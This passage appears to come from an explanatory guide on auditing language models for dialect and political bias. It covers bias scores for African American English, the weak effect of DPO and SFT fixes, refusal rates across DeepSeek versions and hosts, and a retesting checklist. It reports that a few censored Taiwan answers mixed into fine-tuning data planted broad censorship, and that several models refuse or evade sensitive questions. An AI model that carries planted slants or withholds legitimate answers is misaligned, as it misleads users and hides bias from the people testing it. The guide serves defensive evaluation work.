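$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the African American English version and $y_i$ the standard one. If the model thinks "brilliant" twice as likely after $x_i$, that pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An unbiased model would score zero on every trait.

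The original model linked both very flattering and very unflattering traits with African American English, and neutral ones with the standard dialect. None of the three methods changed that pattern much. After DPO, the scores rose by 0.175 on average with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so nearly every trait moved by the same amount and their order hardly changed. When race was named openly, the standard deviation was 0.232, so some traits moved far more than others. This measure is noisier, however, because it depends on a few words for race. The contrast is weaker for tweets that differed in meaning, where the standard deviation was 0.201.

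Using SFT before DPO made the biases harder to shift, with an average change of 0.053 instead of 0.175. This is a problem for developers because the PaLM 2 fix worked poorly without SFT.

Barnhart and colleagues mostly used general data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For two further models, they translated all or half of the data into African American English, and the overall pattern persisted. But translation only exposes a model to more of the dialect and doesn't directly reward it for treating the speakers equally. The researchers also trained only LoRA weights, so their results don't show that a targeted fix would fail. The results do suggest a test that political fixes usually lack, which is to compare a model's responses to paired prompts that differ only in indirect cues to the user's politics. A model might treat "I'm a Republican" and "I'm a Democrat" alike, yet give different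 help to someone who mentions a hunting trip and someone who mentions a climate march.

### Retesting after the model changes

Further training is a risk even when its purpose has nothing to do with politics. Naseh and colleagues used SFT to teach reasoning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,000 examples, and added a few censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other China-related topics, while scores in mathematics and science changed little. Qwen is a Chinese model and may have had some of this tendency already, so the training may have strengthened an old behaviour as well as teaching a new one. Developers often train on answers from other companies' models and could easily overlook a few slanted ones among thousands of mathematics solutions, so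 they should search such data for political content first.

A change of host is another reason to retest a model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 China-sensitive questions to R1 and found that its answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models in all ten categories. The version of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service didn't show this pattern.

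A new release can also undo a fix, because a developer who builds on someone else's model has to start again from different weights. In China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of 50 sensitive questions in Chinese, the first R1 to 30%, and R1's May 2025 update to 2%. In English, the update was slightly more open than the first R1, so a developer testing only in English would have wrongly concluded that censorship had eased. The newer DeepSeek V4 Pro still refused 33.6% of prompts covering many countries in *Cross-National Audit*, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

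After any of these changes, the developer should run the original tests on the exact version that users will get, with the same precision, host, filters and system prompt. The tests should cover:

- the topics the fix targeted, in every language the product supports
- evasive and stock answers as well as refusals
- held-out topics and questions with settled answers
- requests that reveal the user's politics only indirectly
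- topics that an automated search turns up

A clean result on a few prompts is weak evidence. If a model passes all $n$ independent prompts, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 20 test prompts on Taiwan, its true failure rate on the topic could still be as high as about 14%. If it passes all 300 of a larger set, the rate could be as high as 1%. The developer should also read the new answer to every prompt that the model passed before the change and fails now. If those failures cluster on the topics the fix targeted, the old behaviour has probably returned, and the developer should retrain the new version and hold it back until it passes the same tests.
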